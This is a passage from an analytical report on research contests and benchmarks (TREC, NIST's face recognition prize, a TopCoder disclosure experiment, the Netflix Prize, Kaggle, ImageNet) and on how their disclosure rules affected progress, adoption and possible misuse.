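RTI's estimate for web search is much weaker. Respondents thought people could find what they wanted "215% faster" in 2009 than in 1999, which RTI took to mean in about half the time. On average, they credited TREC with 32 per cent of the improvement. RTI calculated that without TREC, Americans would have spent up to 3.15 billion more hours searching over the decade. It left this figure out of the benefit-cost ratio because the answers were so subjective, and because people with worse search engines might have searched less. Varian, by then Google's chief economist, gave another reason for doubt, which applies to most of the decade the survey covered. He praised TREC for reviving research on text search,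 but said it had mattered less to web search since the early 2000s because its collections were too small compared with those of the search companies.

The interviews may be better evidence than the dollar figures of what would have happened without TREC. Many companies said they would have spent whatever it took to build equally good products on the same schedule. Universities could not have afforded to, and would have wasted time on poor data and on repeating other people's failures. Search engines might therefore have improved almost as fast without TREC, but more of the knowledge would have stayed inside companies.

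### A prize for sealed software

In 2017 NIST ran a face recognition contest for IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Face recognition already worked well on passport-style photographs, where people look straight at the camera in good light. IARPA's Chris Boehnen explained in Route Fifty's *Facial recognition improving 'at breakneck speeds'* (2017) that it did much worse on uncontrolled pictures. IARPA offered $50,000 in prizes for software that could recognise people who were not cooperating and might not know a camera was there.

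The participation agreement, NIST's *The Face Recognition Prize Challenge (FRPC 2017)* (2017), let firms keep their methods secret. They submitted encrypted, compiled programs without source code, and NIST promised not to pass them to anyone else. But NIST would publish every result under the firm's name, and a firm could withdraw only before NIST received its program. NIST tested 41 algorithms from 16 developers between June and September, according to its *Face Recognition Prize Challenge 2017*.

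NTechLab, a Russian company, won two of the three prizes, and the Chinese company Yitu won the third. Each took home $25,000. Grother, Ngan and colleagues (2017) give the results in *The 2017 IARPA Face Recognition Prize Challenge (FRPC)*:

- **Verification accuracy ($20,000, NTechLab).** The program had to decide whether two news photographs showed the same person. A stricter program accepts fewer strangers but misses more true matches, so NIST set every program to accept one pair of strangers in 1,000. At that setting NTechLab's missed 22 per cent of true matches, the lowest rate of any entrant.
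- **Identification accuracy ($25,000, Yitu).** The program had to find a face from a video frame among 691,282 portraits, with a false alarm in only one search in 1,000. Yitu's missed the fewest people.
- **Identification speed ($5,000, NTechLab).** One of NTechLab's programs searched all 691,282 portraits in about 590 microseconds, or 0.0006 seconds.

The contest probably produced little new technology, because NIST began accepting programs in June 2017, only two months after the date of its agreement, and $50,000 is a small sum for companies with products to sell. Grother and colleagues attribute the field's recent progress to better machine learning, free software, fast processors, huge collections of faces from the web, open benchmarks and published research. The winners therefore drew on work that was largely open, although the contest itself was secretive. Without the prize, they would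 almost certainly have built much the same programs, but outsiders would have known less about how good the programs were.

Rivals could still learn something from the scores. When NIST enlarged the collection about 43-fold, from 16,000 faces to 691,282, NTechLab's fast program took less than three times as long to search it. A program that checked faces one at a time would have taken about 43 times as long. An engineer could infer that NTechLab's program organised the faces in advance and skipped most of them during a search. Grother and colleagues confirmed this, reporting that it relied on a "proprietary" data structure that took almost 11 hours to build. The next fastest program, from Yitu, took about 20 times as long to search. The scores could therefore have shown rivals that much faster searches were possible, though they still had to design the structure themselves. Nobody has traced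 whether any of them did so because of the contest.

### Rankings as advertising

The ranking was probably worth more to the winners than the prize money. NTechLab's product FindFace could match a photograph of a stranger to a profile on the Russian social network VKontakte. ExecutiveBiz reported that the company's chief executive, Mikhail Ivanov, hoped publicity from the contest would bring more work with public safety groups around the world.

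NIST required any firm that quoted the test results to add that they did not constitute an endorsement by NIST, but the rule did not bind journalists. The trade news site Biometric Update, in *Yitu Tech ranks first in ID accuracy at Face Recognition Prize Challenge*, called Yitu's victory "an endorsement of Yitu's algorithms". Identity Week, another trade outlet, reported in *Russian and Chinese firms win face recognition contest* that FindFace could match a face correctly 99.9 per cent of the time. That figure looks like a misreading of the test's setting, under which a program correctly rejected 999 of every 1,000 pairs of different people. At that setting, FindFace missed more than a fifth of true matches on the test's photographs.

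Both winners later faced sanctions over surveillance. In October 2019 the US Commerce Department put Yitu on its Entity List, two years after another part of the US government had given the company a prize. The listing, which restricts American exports to Yitu, was a response to the company's part in the surveillance of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. In 2023 the European Union sanctioned NTechLab because the authorities in Moscow had used its software to identify and detain protesters.

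The prize probably did little to cause either use. Chinese and Russian authorities had firms nearby and little need for an American ranking to find them. But keeping the winning software secret did nothing to prevent such uses either. Secrecy kept rivals and others from copying the software for free, but the winners could still sell it. NIST's agreement contains no safety criterion and does not restrict who may buy or use the software afterwards. To affect this risk, the rules would have had to cover who could buy the software as well as who could copy it.

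### What the public learned

NIST can run sealed software on photographs that it could never publish, such as the mugshots and visa pictures in the prize collection. Companies can take part without revealing their code, and the public gets error rates from an organisation that doesn't sell the software. Without NIST's figure of 22 per cent, few people could have challenged the 99.9 per cent reported in the press.

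The contest was much less useful for finding out whether the programs worked equally well for everyone. When NIST tested whether programs would confuse two strangers, it paired photographs without regard to sex, age or race. Two people of different sexes and ages are easy to tell apart, so an average over all the pairs can hide frequent mistakes between people who look alike. NIST had also promised to use the entries only for the prize test unless their owners agreed, so it could not freely rerun them to investigate.

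In December 2019 NIST published an analysis of 189 algorithms from 99 developers by demographic group, based on its continuing test of face recognition companies. When comparing two photographs, many of the algorithms wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces. A false match can lead police to investigate an innocent person. The gap varied greatly between algorithms, so a buyer could use the results to choose a fairer one.

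In speech recognition, open data let anyone look for problems such as racial imbalance. TIMIT's documentation lists the race of its 630 speakers, most of them employees of Texas Instruments. Of these, 578 were white and 26 were Black. Researchers could see this imbalance before building anything, but people still used the recordings, and early systems worked less well for some groups than for others. By the early 2020s, *Datasets* notes, no major open benchmark offered enough data to train a speech system as good as those of the largest companies, which relied on their own data. Outsiders could no longer inspect much of the data behind the best systems, but researchers still measured racial gaps in the companies' products.

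NIST's face recognition tests had the same limit. NIST could measure the gap in results between Asian and white faces but couldn't trace its cause, because the companies had sealed their software and kept their training data. Some algorithms from Asian developers showed no large gap, and NIST suggested that more varied training photographs might explain this.

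## A programming contest run under two disclosure rules

DARPA's speech teams explained their methods to one another, while the face recognition companies kept theirs secret. The two fields differed in so many other ways that comparing them cannot show how sharing affects a contest. Boudreau and Lakhani (2015) tested this directly in *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse* by running the same programming contest in three separate groups at once and varying the rule on when entrants could see each other's code.

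Under final disclosure, entrants see their rivals' work only when the contest ends. Patents and journal articles work similarly, because they reveal finished work. Under intermediate disclosure, entrants see their rivals' work while the contest is still running. In the Human Genome Project, laboratories in at least 19 countries similarly agreed to release DNA sequences within 24 hours of discovering them.

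### The contest

The contest took place on TopCoder, a website that runs programming competitions. Contestants wrote programs to solve a problem from Harvard Medical School: working out which gene segments had combined to form each of 100,000 genetic sequences. A computer scored every program for accuracy and speed. Over two weeks, coders could submit a version, see its score, improve it and submit again.

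The 733 people who signed up came from 69 countries. A little under half were professionals and the rest were students. TopCoder rates its members on past contests, much as chess federations rate players. Boudreau and Lakhani ranked the volunteers by this rating, took them three at a time from the top, and assigned one of each three at random to each group:

- **Closed group (final disclosure).** Nobody could see anyone else's code during the contest, and discussing it with a rival meant disqualification.
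- **Open group (intermediate disclosure).** Every program appeared on a list as soon as its author submitted it, and anyone in the group could read and copy it.
- **Mixed group.** The closed rule applied in the first week and the open rule in the second, when all the code from the first week became visible.

Even the closed group could see everyone's scores throughout, because TopCoder insisted on it. The experiment therefore tests the effect of showing code to people who can already see that a high score is possible.

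### Paying for reused work

Each group had $1,000 in prizes a week. In the closed group, the five best programs won $500, $250, $125, $75 and $50. In the open group, the same scheme would have favoured anyone who copied the leading program at the last minute and improved it slightly. Boudreau and Lakhani therefore gave half of the open group's money to the five best programs and half to the people whose code had gone into them.

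Entrants had to list the earlier programs they had used and estimate what percentage of their own program came from each. Boudreau and Lakhani added up the percentages that the five winners reported. For example, if the winner credits 40 per cent to Ana and 20 per cent to Ben, and the runner-up credits 50 per cent to Ana, then Ana has 90 points and Ben has 20, so Ana gets the larger reuse prize even if her own program came twelfth. Crediting someone else did not reduce an entrant's own prize, so entrants had little reason to hide what they had reused or to estimate it carefully.

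### Incentive against reuse

Boudreau and Lakhani expected openness to create what they call an incentives-versus-reuse trade-off. Entrants who can reuse a rival's code don't have to solve the same problem again. But entrants gain less from a good idea if every rival can see it a minute later, so they may not bother to look for one.

They expected the loss of incentive to be worse for unfinished work. A patent or an article is finished and has a name on it, so other people can license or cite it. Credit is much harder to assign for a half-working routine that five people have since rewritten.

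They also expected the open group to explore fewer ideas. Aircraft engineers pursued at least four kinds of landing gear in parallel before they settled on retractable wheels. If they had watched each other's tests from the start, they might have settled sooner, though perhaps on a worse design.

### Less work, better programs

| | Closed | Mixed | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| People assigned | 245 | 244 | 244 |
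| People who submitted a program | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Programs submitted | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Programs per participant | 6.9 | 5.5 | 3.0 |
| Different approaches tried | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best score (out of 100) | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| Median score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

People in the open group worked less. Only 14 per cent of them submitted anything, compared with 19 per cent in the closed group. Participants reported working 10.0 hours on average in the open group and 14.1 in the closed group. If the 60 per cent who answered the question about hours were typical, the open group put in about 330 hours altogether and the closed group about 650.

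The paper lists 3.9 programs per participant for the open group, but 99 programs from 33 people is 3.0 each. The paper also reports a 56 per cent drop from the closed group's figure to the open group's. A figure of 3.0 would be a drop of 57 per cent, while 3.9 would be a drop of only 44 per cent.

The open group produced a much better winning program with about half the work. Thirty of its 33 participants read other people's code, opening programs an average of 34 times each, mostly in the first week.

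The benefit went mainly to the strongest entrants. The top tenth of participants scored at least 94 in the open group and at least 47 in the closed group, but the median participant did slightly worse in the open group. A review of the experiment on the legal scholarship site Jotwell suggests that perhaps only skilled coders could borrow from others' work. That would fit Shevlane and Dafoe's point that publication helps only people who can use what they read.

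The evidence that openness reduced variety is weaker than it looks. Three experts classified every program by which of ten basic techniques it combined, and found 27 distinct combinations in the closed group and 19 in the open group. But the open group submitted less than a third as many programs, and fewer programs usually produce fewer combinations. Relative to the number of programs submitted, the open group tried more combinations than the closed group.

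A better measure is how much the programs clustered around a few approaches. The Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of each approach's share of the programs, is higher when a few approaches dominate. It was 0.099 in the closed group, about what ten equally popular approaches would give, and 0.149 in the open group, equivalent to about seven. The open group's programs were therefore moderately more concentrated, and all of them used approaches from the better half, as ranked by the best score anyone achieved with each.

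### One group for each rule

Boudreau and Lakhani wanted large groups so that they could see who chose to take part as well as how well people did. With 733 volunteers, they had one group for each rule and almost no replication. They warn that a chance event could have shaped a whole group's results. For example, one brilliant program on the second day could have raised the score of everyone who read it, so the 33 participants in the open group are not 33 independent tests of the open rule. They say that the trade-off should hold elsewhere, but that the open group's better score may not.

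The mixed group provides some evidence that neither of the other two groups' results was a fluke, because it came between them on participation, submissions, approaches and best score. However, its median score was higher than both of theirs, and it tested a third rule instead of repeating one of the first two.

The prizes also make the results harder to interpret. The weekly prize for the best program was $500 in the closed group but only $250 in the open group. As Jotwell points out, this makes it difficult to say that disclosure itself reduced the incentive to work. The experiment compares secrecy and larger prizes for winning with openness and prizes split between winning and being copied. A sponsor who wanted to reward reuse from a fixed budget would also have to offer less for winning.

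Competition probably does not explain why the open group worked less. In *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments*, Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti (2015) found that extra rivals made most people perform worse and the most skilled perform better, using data from 755 TopCoder contests that assigned entrants at random. The open group had fewer active rivals, which should have encouraged most of its members.

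### The Netflix Prize

The Netflix Prize ran for almost three years under a disclosure rule somewhere between the open and closed ones. In October 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental company, released 100 million of its customers' film ratings. It offered $1 million to a team that could predict 3 million other ratings at least 10 per cent better than its own system, Cinematch.

Netflix measured accuracy by root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared gap between predicted and actual ratings. Cinematch's error was 0.9525 stars, so a winner needed to get below about 0.857.

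Netflix also offered a progress prize of $50,000 a year for the best result so far. To collect either prize, winners had to license their method to the company and "describe to the world how you did it and why it works" (Netflix, 2006), but they did not have to publish their code. A team could keep its method secret by turning down the money (Wikipedia, *Netflix Prize*, 2010). The progress prizes were therefore a slow form of intermediate disclosure, with rivals waiting up to a year to read about the leading method.

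KorBell won the first progress prize in November 2007 with an improvement of 8.43 per cent. *Innovation and learning performance implications of free revealing and knowledge brokering* (Villarroel, Taylor and Tucci, 2013) reports that its solution combined several approaches that others had developed. After KorBell published its method, competitors took almost two more years to gain the remaining 1.57 percentage points. The eventual winner, BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, was a merger of three teams. The Ensemble, which tied with it on score, had grown out of 23 earlier teams.

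Teams also shared a great deal without any rule requiring it. On 7 January 2007, 97 days into the contest, one team posted its entire source code. Others explained and extended it in a discussion that continued until May 2009. When Villarroel and colleagues surveyed contestants after the contest, 13 per cent said they had released their own code and 44 per cent said they had used someone else's. Only about 140 of the tens of thousands of contestants answered these questions, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but they suggest that a few people's code reached many others.

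Scores on the Netflix leaderboard bunched together over the last four months of the first year, even as more teams joined. Villarroel and colleagues then simulated competing teams and found that more sharing improved the average result, but the best possible result required limiting how much people carried ideas between teams. In Boudreau and Lakhani's experiment with real coders, however, the open group had the better top score. That is stronger evidence than a simulation, even though the experiment had only one group for each rule.

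Nobody knows how the Netflix Prize would have gone without the progress prizes. The data alone might have prompted much of the research. *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks* (2010), a California Institute of Technology account in Engineering & Science, called the size of the dataset more important than the $1 million, because researchers were used to working with much smaller datasets.

When Netflix announced the winners, it said it required publication so that businesses in many fields could benefit. The winners could also license their work to other companies. But the ratings came from people renting DVDs, and Villarroel and colleagues suspect that the methods became less useful once customers could stream a film and switch to another halfway through.

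### Leaderboards and shared code on Kaggle

Lemus and Marshall (2020), in *Dynamic Tournament Design*, measured the effect of a leaderboard by running 44 contests on Kaggle for 220 students. Each contest had five students and a $50 gift card as its prize, and a random half had a public leaderboard. The contests with a leaderboard attracted about 39 submissions on average, compared with about 8 for the others, and their best scores were higher. The contests were tiny, but Lemus and Marshall ran 22 under each rule, which is far better replication than Boudreau and Lakhani's one.

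Kaggle's commercial contests all have leaderboards, so Lemus and Marshall modelled 57 of them to estimate what would have happened without leaderboards. They concluded that leaderboards increased submissions by 21 per cent and the best score by 1.7 per cent on average, but lowered the best score in about a fifth of the contests.

A high score encourages some teams and discourages others. When somebody raised the top score sharply, total submissions fell by about 2 per cent, but the teams that went on to finish in the top ten submitted more. This evidence on the demonstration effect suggests that news of what is possible spurs on the people most able to match it, while others give up.

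Sponsors can also use prize money to keep people working before the contest ends. Lemus and Marshall (2025) found in *Contingent Prizes in Dynamic Contests* that contests do better when prizes depend partly on what happens during the contest and not only on the final ranking. Netflix also used its progress prizes to buy early disclosure.

Kaggle encourages contestants to share code but does not require it (*Kaggle forecasting competitions*, 2020). In *To Share, or Not to Share?*, Tausczik and Wang (2017) studied 25 contests and found that 10 per cent of users shared code during a contest. Users who were doing moderately well were the most likely to share. Sharing improved individuals' results but not the results of the contest as a whole.

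*Eliciting Best Practices for Collaboration with Computational Notebooks* (2022) describes research by Cheng and Zachry which found that expert Kaggle users tend to share only partial, high-level solutions during a contest and withhold the strategic details. This differs from what happened in Boudreau and Lakhani's open group, probably because the leaders there had no choice about sharing.

People often share groundwork. *The ASHRAE Great Energy Predictor III competition* (2020) examined 415 notebooks, documents that combine code with its results, from a contest to predict energy use. Almost half dealt with preparing the data. Contestants saw this sharing as a way to put everyone on equal terms for dull tasks such as finding faulty readings. Almost 84 per cent of the notebooks used the same kind of model, gradient boosting trees, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees.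 Contestants may have copied one another, or the method may have suited the problem.

*Does Exposure to Shared Solutions Lead to Better Outcomes?*, by Hou, Chen and Gu, studied 237 Kaggle contests with cash prizes and found that weaker teams gained more from shared code than stronger ones. The average effect on newcomers was very small. A 10 per cent increase in the number of shared notebooks was associated with first scores about 0.01 standard deviations higher, and the result was only marginally significant. Sharing had both benefits and drawbacks for the best score in a contest.

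### What a delay would cost

A sponsor worried about misuse might want to keep code secret until a contest ends. Boudreau and Lakhani's results suggest that more people would then take part and work harder, but the best program might be much worse. The mixed rule looks like a good compromise, since it kept almost as many participants as the closed rule and achieved part of the open rule's improvement in the best score. A sponsor would need to see that result repeated before relying on it.

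Boudreau and Lakhani measured performance within the contest and did not follow the code after the two weeks, so their results do not show which rule spreads a technique faster to outsiders or does more harm. They did record that 46 people in the open group who never submitted a program opened other people's code 335 times. These readers may have been curious or decided they could not win. The sponsor of a contest about a dual-use technique would want to know who such readers were.

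But only members of the open group could read its code during the contest. A sponsor can therefore let entrants learn from each other without publishing their work to everyone. It could check entrants' identities, let them share code during the contest, and decide about public release after examining the winning program. More readers would mean more chances of a leak, and nobody has tested how such a rule compares with full publication. Two current AI contests require or practise early publication. ARC Prize makes teams publish before they receive their final scores, and the NanoGPT speedrun, a race to train a small language model, shares each new record as it comes.

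The effect of secrecy also depends on the length of the contest. Secrecy until the end of a two-week contest delays outsiders by two weeks at most, which gives defenders almost no time to prepare. In a contest as long as the Netflix Prize, secrecy could delay outsiders by nearly three years, but rival teams would spend those years solving the same problems separately.

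## ImageNet, Kaggle and the adoption of winning methods

Boudreau and Lakhani did not track their coders' programs after the contest ended, and few organisers do. But ImageNet held the same contest every year and its teams described their methods each time, so their descriptions show who adopted a winning method and how well they used it.

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million photographs that online workers sorted by hand into over 20,000 categories. From 2010 its creators ran a yearly contest on part of it, with the common task method that DARPA had used for speech recognition. Every team trained on the same 1.2 million pictures in 1,000 categories, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), and the organisers scored every program on the same unseen pictures.

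A photograph labelled "banana" may also show a bowl and a table, so each program could make five guesses per picture. The score was the top-5 error rate:

error = (1/*N*) × Σᵢ minⱼ *d*ᵢⱼ

Here *N* is the number of test pictures, and *d*ᵢⱼ is 0 if guess *j* for picture *i* matches the label and 1 otherwise. Because the formula takes the minimum over the five guesses, one right guess is enough. A trained person gets about 5 per cent of the pictures wrong.

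### AlexNet

The winners of the ImageNet contest in 2010 and 2011 had error rates of 28.2 and 25.8 per cent. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto got 16.4 per cent. The runner-up, a team from the University of Tokyo, got 26.2 per cent, slightly worse than the previous year's winner, although the categories had changed. ImageNet also lists an error rate of 15.3 per cent for a version of the Toronto system trained on extra pictures, and histories often give that figure instead.

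The other five teams used features that people had designed, such as the directions of edges around each point in a picture. They combined these into a long list of numbers and trained a simple classifier on it. The Toronto program, later called AlexNet, was a convolutional neural network, which learns its own features. Its first layer slides small filters across the picture, each responding to a pattern such as an edge or a patch of colour, and later layers combine those responses into more complex patterns. Training adjusts the filters and the rest of the network to reduce errors. AlexNet had five such layers, three more that combined their output, and 60 million adjustable numbers. The team used a method called dropout, which randomly switches off some of the network's artificial neurons at each training step, to stop it from memorising the training pictures. Training took about a week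 on two graphics chips made for video games.

The team published a paper in December 2012, and Krizhevsky put his code for training such networks on graphics chips online as cuda-convnet. AlexNet's own source code came out only in March 2025, as Hsu reports in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (2025). Google had bought the three researchers' company, and Google staff worked with the Computer History Museum for five years to secure the release, according to the University of Toronto's *Neural network behind Geoffrey Hinton's Nobel Prize to be preserved*. The method had spread long before then through the paper, the training code and other people's copies.

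### How fast other teams switched

The teams' descriptions of their entries, in ImageNet's *Results of ILSVRC2013* and the results pages for 2012 and 2014, give these counts for the main classification contest:

| | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| Teams using deep networks | 1 | 16 | at least 19 |
| Share using deep networks | 17% | 89% | at least 86% |
| Teams matching AlexNet's 16.4% error | 1 | 9 | 15 |
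| Winner's error rate | 16.4% | 11.7% | 6.7% |

The 2014 figure is a minimum because three teams' entries do not make their method clear. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers' history of the contest, puts the figure at "almost all teams".

New entrants account for much of the jump in 2013, so the five teams that lost in 2012 are better evidence that people changed their minds. The University of Amsterdam and Oxford teams both switched to convolutional networks by the next contest and roughly halved their error rates. The Tokyo team kept its old approach in 2013, with an error rate of 24.4 per cent, and added a convolutional network in 2014. The other two teams, which shared some members, did not return.

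Several teams copied AlexNet directly. One from the National University of Singapore thanked "Alex for sharing the core code". A group at Berkeley rebuilt the network, except for one step that altered the colours of the training pictures, and published its version as free software called Decaf. The group's report came out in October 2013, about a year after AlexNet. Yangqing Jia, a member of the group, then wrote a successor called Caffe, which several teams used to build their 2014 entries. The Amsterdam team had a network running on an iPhone 5s in 2013. It processed two pictures a second, with almost the same error rate as AlexNet.

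Teams found it easier to adopt deep networks than to match AlexNet's results with them. Of the 16 teams that used deep networks in 2013, seven did worse than AlexNet had the year before, and three of those were no more than about a percentage point better than the 2012 runner-up, which used hand-designed features. Part of the gap arose because AlexNet's score averaged several networks, while Berkeley entered only one. The share of teams using a method therefore overstates the share that can get the results that made it famous. Measured by results, half of the teams in 2013 had caught up with AlexNet.

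One of the three weakest was a research institute of China's Ministry of Public Security, which had built its network on Krizhevsky's code. Its error rate was 26.2 per cent in 2013 and 11.5 per cent in 2014, when it also used outside data. A police organisation could therefore pick up the technique within about a year and use it well within two, though the contest results don't show what the institute did with the method afterwards. The contest's rules didn't restrict who could do so, and they favoured openness, since ImageNet's 2014 results page marks as winners only teams that were willing to reveal their methods.

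### XGBoost

XGBoost spread through Kaggle contests two years later. It is a program for gradient boosting, the method behind most of the notebooks shared in the Kaggle contest to predict energy use. Gradient boosting builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. Suppose the trees so far value three similar houses at £200,000 each, but the houses sold for £230,000, £240,000 and £250,000. The next tree groups the three houses and adds the same correction to each. To calculate it, XGBoost divides the total shortfall of £120,000 by the number of houses plus a penalty, λ. With λ set to 1, the correction is 120,000 ÷ (3 + 1), or £30,000, rather than the average shortfall of £40,000. The penalty reduces corrections by a larger proportion in groups with fewer examples. Gradient boosting was already more than ten years old, and much of XGBoost's appeal was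 that it ran far faster than earlier gradient boosting programs.

Tianqi Chen, a doctoral student at the University of Washington, used his program XGBoost in a 2014 Kaggle contest to find signs of the Higgs boson in simulated data from CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. He shared the program with his rivals during the contest. An entrant using neural networks won, but Chen and his teammate Tong He received a special award for the method most useful to physicists.

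In a 2016 paper, Chen and his supervisor Carlos Guestrin counted the methods used in 29 winning solutions that Kaggle's blog published in 2015. XGBoost appeared in 17 of them, eight of which used it alone to train their models. Deep neural networks came second, with 11.

### What the percentages leave out

Chen and Guestrin counted only winners who wrote up their solutions. Their count is little evidence of how much XGBoost helped unless we also know how many losers used it. If 20 per cent of all entrants used it, its users won nearly six times as often as everyone else (17 ÷ 0.2 against 12 ÷ 0.8). If 59 per cent did, it gave them no advantage. Nobody published the share of all entrants who used it. ImageNet's adoption figures are more informative because its results include the losers, although people with no graphics chips or no hope of winning probably stayed away.

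An entry can also count as using a method that contributed very little to its result. Nine of the 17 winners that used XGBoost combined it with other methods, and the count does not show how much XGBoost contributed. In a 2013 ImageNet entry, an IBM team averaged a conventional classifier with its neural networks, and the error rate fell only from 20.8 to 20.7 per cent.

Adoption figures also depend on what counts as the method. By the time of the energy contest, Microsoft and the Russian company Yandex had released rival programs for gradient boosting, so XGBoost could lose users while gradient boosting itself spread further. The rival programs also suggest that without Chen's program, Kaggle's contestants would probably have had something similar within about three years.

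Better hardware arrived at the same time as AlexNet, which makes the contest's own effect hard to isolate. NVIDIA (2015), which makes the chips, reports that their use in the contest became widespread after 2012 and that it had supplied hardware for two years to teams that needed it. Some teams may have switched to neural networks partly because a manufacturer supplied the hardware. But the chips alone did not produce the breakthrough, since the Amsterdam team had already used one in 2011 to train a conventional classifier.

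Larger datasets explain only part of the later progress. The organisers did not change the classification data after 2012, so the fall in the winning error rate from 16.4 to 6.7 per cent must have come from better methods and more computing. In a separate contest to locate objects in pictures, the training data did grow between 2013 and 2014, and *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* separates the effect of more data from that of better methods. The Amsterdam team's old method scored 22.6 per cent (higher is better) with the original training data and 26.3 per cent with the larger dataset. The team's new method scored 32.0 per cent with the larger dataset.

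Neural networks would almost certainly have taken over image recognition without the ImageNet contest. Speech researchers were already adopting them in 2012, and Dan Cireșan and colleagues in Switzerland had won smaller image contests in 2011 with convolutional networks trained on graphics chips. Those wins persuaded few people. ImageNet persuaded more because it was larger and harder, the leading teams using the old approach had all entered, and a neural network beat them by ten percentage points. The contest probably brought the switch forward by a year or two, mostly by showing how well neural networks worked.

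### Do benchmarks narrow research?

A contest that can convert a field in a year can also lead it to drop everything else. Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) argue in *The Benchmark Lottery* that a method's success depends partly on whether it happens to suit the tests researchers have agreed to use. They took the scores of more than 55 language models on the eight tasks of the SuperGLUE benchmark and ranked the models again on every possible selection of tasks. The 70 possible selections of four tasks produced six different winners and almost 60 different orders for the top three.

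Depending on which tasks were chosen, any of six models out of more than 55 could come first. The choice of tasks therefore decided between strong candidates and did not lift a poor one to the top. It could still matter a great deal, because researchers tend to build on whichever model wins. Dehghani and colleagues point out that the winner then gets more tuning and follow-up work, which improves it further, and nobody learns what the same effort would have done for a rival.

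Researchers also test their ideas on a narrow range of data. Bernard Koch and colleagues found in 2021 that researchers working on a given task increasingly relied on the same few datasets, and that datasets created by just twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all recorded uses. Researchers may therefore overlook methods that would do well on other data.

Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) make the most ambitious version of the critique in *Position*. They borrow the term "exaptation" from biology, where it means a trait that evolved for one purpose and later became decisive for another, as when jaw bones became part of the mammalian ear. Ideas can have a similar history. Graphics chips were built for games, and neural networks lost ground in the late 1990s to a method called support vector machines, which did better on the benchmarks of the time. An idea can be reused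 this way only if somebody keeps working on it while it scores badly. Lotfi and colleagues argue that benchmarks make this harder and so impose an "exaptation tax".

They think the tax matters most for AI safety. What counts as safe or aligned behaviour is a judgement on which people disagree, unlike whether a photograph contains a bird. A benchmark that fixes one definition too early could steer researchers away from a better one. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 critiques, cites evidence that scores on safety benchmarks correlate closely with general capability, so a developer could advertise a more capable model as a safer one. The European Union's AI Act relies on benchmarks in several places, which would make a poor measure harder to replace.

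One objection is that nobody can identify an idea that was lost because of benchmarks, since every example in the argument eventually succeeded. Lotfi and colleagues concede this, and compare their position to protecting species without knowing which will turn out to be essential. Their evidence that research has narrowed is weak. A 2020 study by Klinger and colleagues found that the range of topics in AI research had stopped growing, but computing costs and the influence of industry could explain that too. Another study they cite, of 41 million papers, concerns scientists who use AI tools and has little bearing on benchmarks.

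AlexNet's history supports both sides. Neural networks spent years out of favour and survived because a few researchers kept working on them. But the old benchmarks may have measured them accurately at the time, since the networks needed data and chips that did not yet exist. Once those existed, a public contest let three researchers using an unfashionable method persuade most of their rivals within a year. A panel of experts in hand-designed features probably would not have changed its mind so quickly.

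In his Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay, Moritz Hardt accepts the usual complaints about benchmarks but argues that they have worked better than theory gave reason to expect. Statisticians advise keeping test data locked away, but machine-learning researchers put theirs on the internet and competed on it for years. Even so, the models that ranked highest on ImageNet also tended to rank highest on other datasets. Researchers also built ImageNot, a deliberately different dataset of the same size made from messy web data, and trained the main models of the ImageNet era on it from scratch. The models ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet, though their scores changed.

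This is a good answer to the lottery argument for image recognition, where each model did one task and everyone trained on the same data, but a weaker one for language models. Hardt himself says that benchmarks combining many tasks have less stable rankings, and that adding a few weak models can change the order at the top. Dehghani and colleagues found unstable rankings in a benchmark of this kind. ImageNot also can't settle the argument about exaptation, because it compared only methods already developed for ImageNet.

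### Tests that double as training

Data made for one ImageNet contest also helped teams in another. In the 2014 contest to locate objects, most teams in the division that allowed outside data started from networks already trained on ImageNet's classification pictures. Google's team won that division with a score of 43.9 per cent, against 37.2 per cent for the best team without outside data. The organisers estimate that the extra pictures added only 1 to 4 points to a given method's score, too little to explain all of Google's lead.

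Those teams used the training pictures, as the organisers intended. Language models learn from text collected across the web, which may include the test questions. Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, cite audits that found an overlap of more than 45 per cent on question-answering benchmarks. When testers hid an answer in questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, GPT-4 supplied it in 57 per cent of cases. Memorising an answer adds very little to a model's ability, so such leaks mainly make the test less reliable.

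Any benchmark that a computer can score can also serve as a training environment, in which a model practises solving problems rather than memorising answers. The model attempts each problem many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a model called R1-Zero this way, on problems with checkable answers. Its score on a 2024 American mathematics contest rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. DeepSeek published the model but not the problems used to train it.

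SWE-Gym, which Jiayi Pan and colleagues presented in 2025, made the training problems public too. It contains 2,438 tasks in the format of SWE-bench, a test in which a model must repair real software so that the project's own checks pass, but the tasks come from other projects. Training on fewer than 500 successful attempts at these tasks raised one open model's score on a version of SWE-bench from 7 to about 21 per cent. Because the practice tasks came from different software, the model must have learned something about repairing programs in general. Anyone can download the tasks and use them to train another model. Some prize winners in mathematics have also released training problems.

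Akhtar and colleagues found in 2026 that leading models had reached the ceiling on many of sixty language-model benchmarks, and Lotfi and colleagues observe that researchers usually respond by building new ones. Each new benchmark with public tasks and an automatic scorer adds to the supply of exercises.

A sponsor can limit this by keeping the tasks private and publishing only the scores. Wohnig and colleagues propose secret tests that the organisers continually renew, releasing old questions so that outsiders can check them. That is a sensible compromise for arithmetic or grammar, but if the test measured skill at breaking into computers, every batch of retired questions would give attackers training material. The organisers would have to weigh that against the value of letting outsiders check the test.

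## Protein structure contests and the copying of AlphaFold

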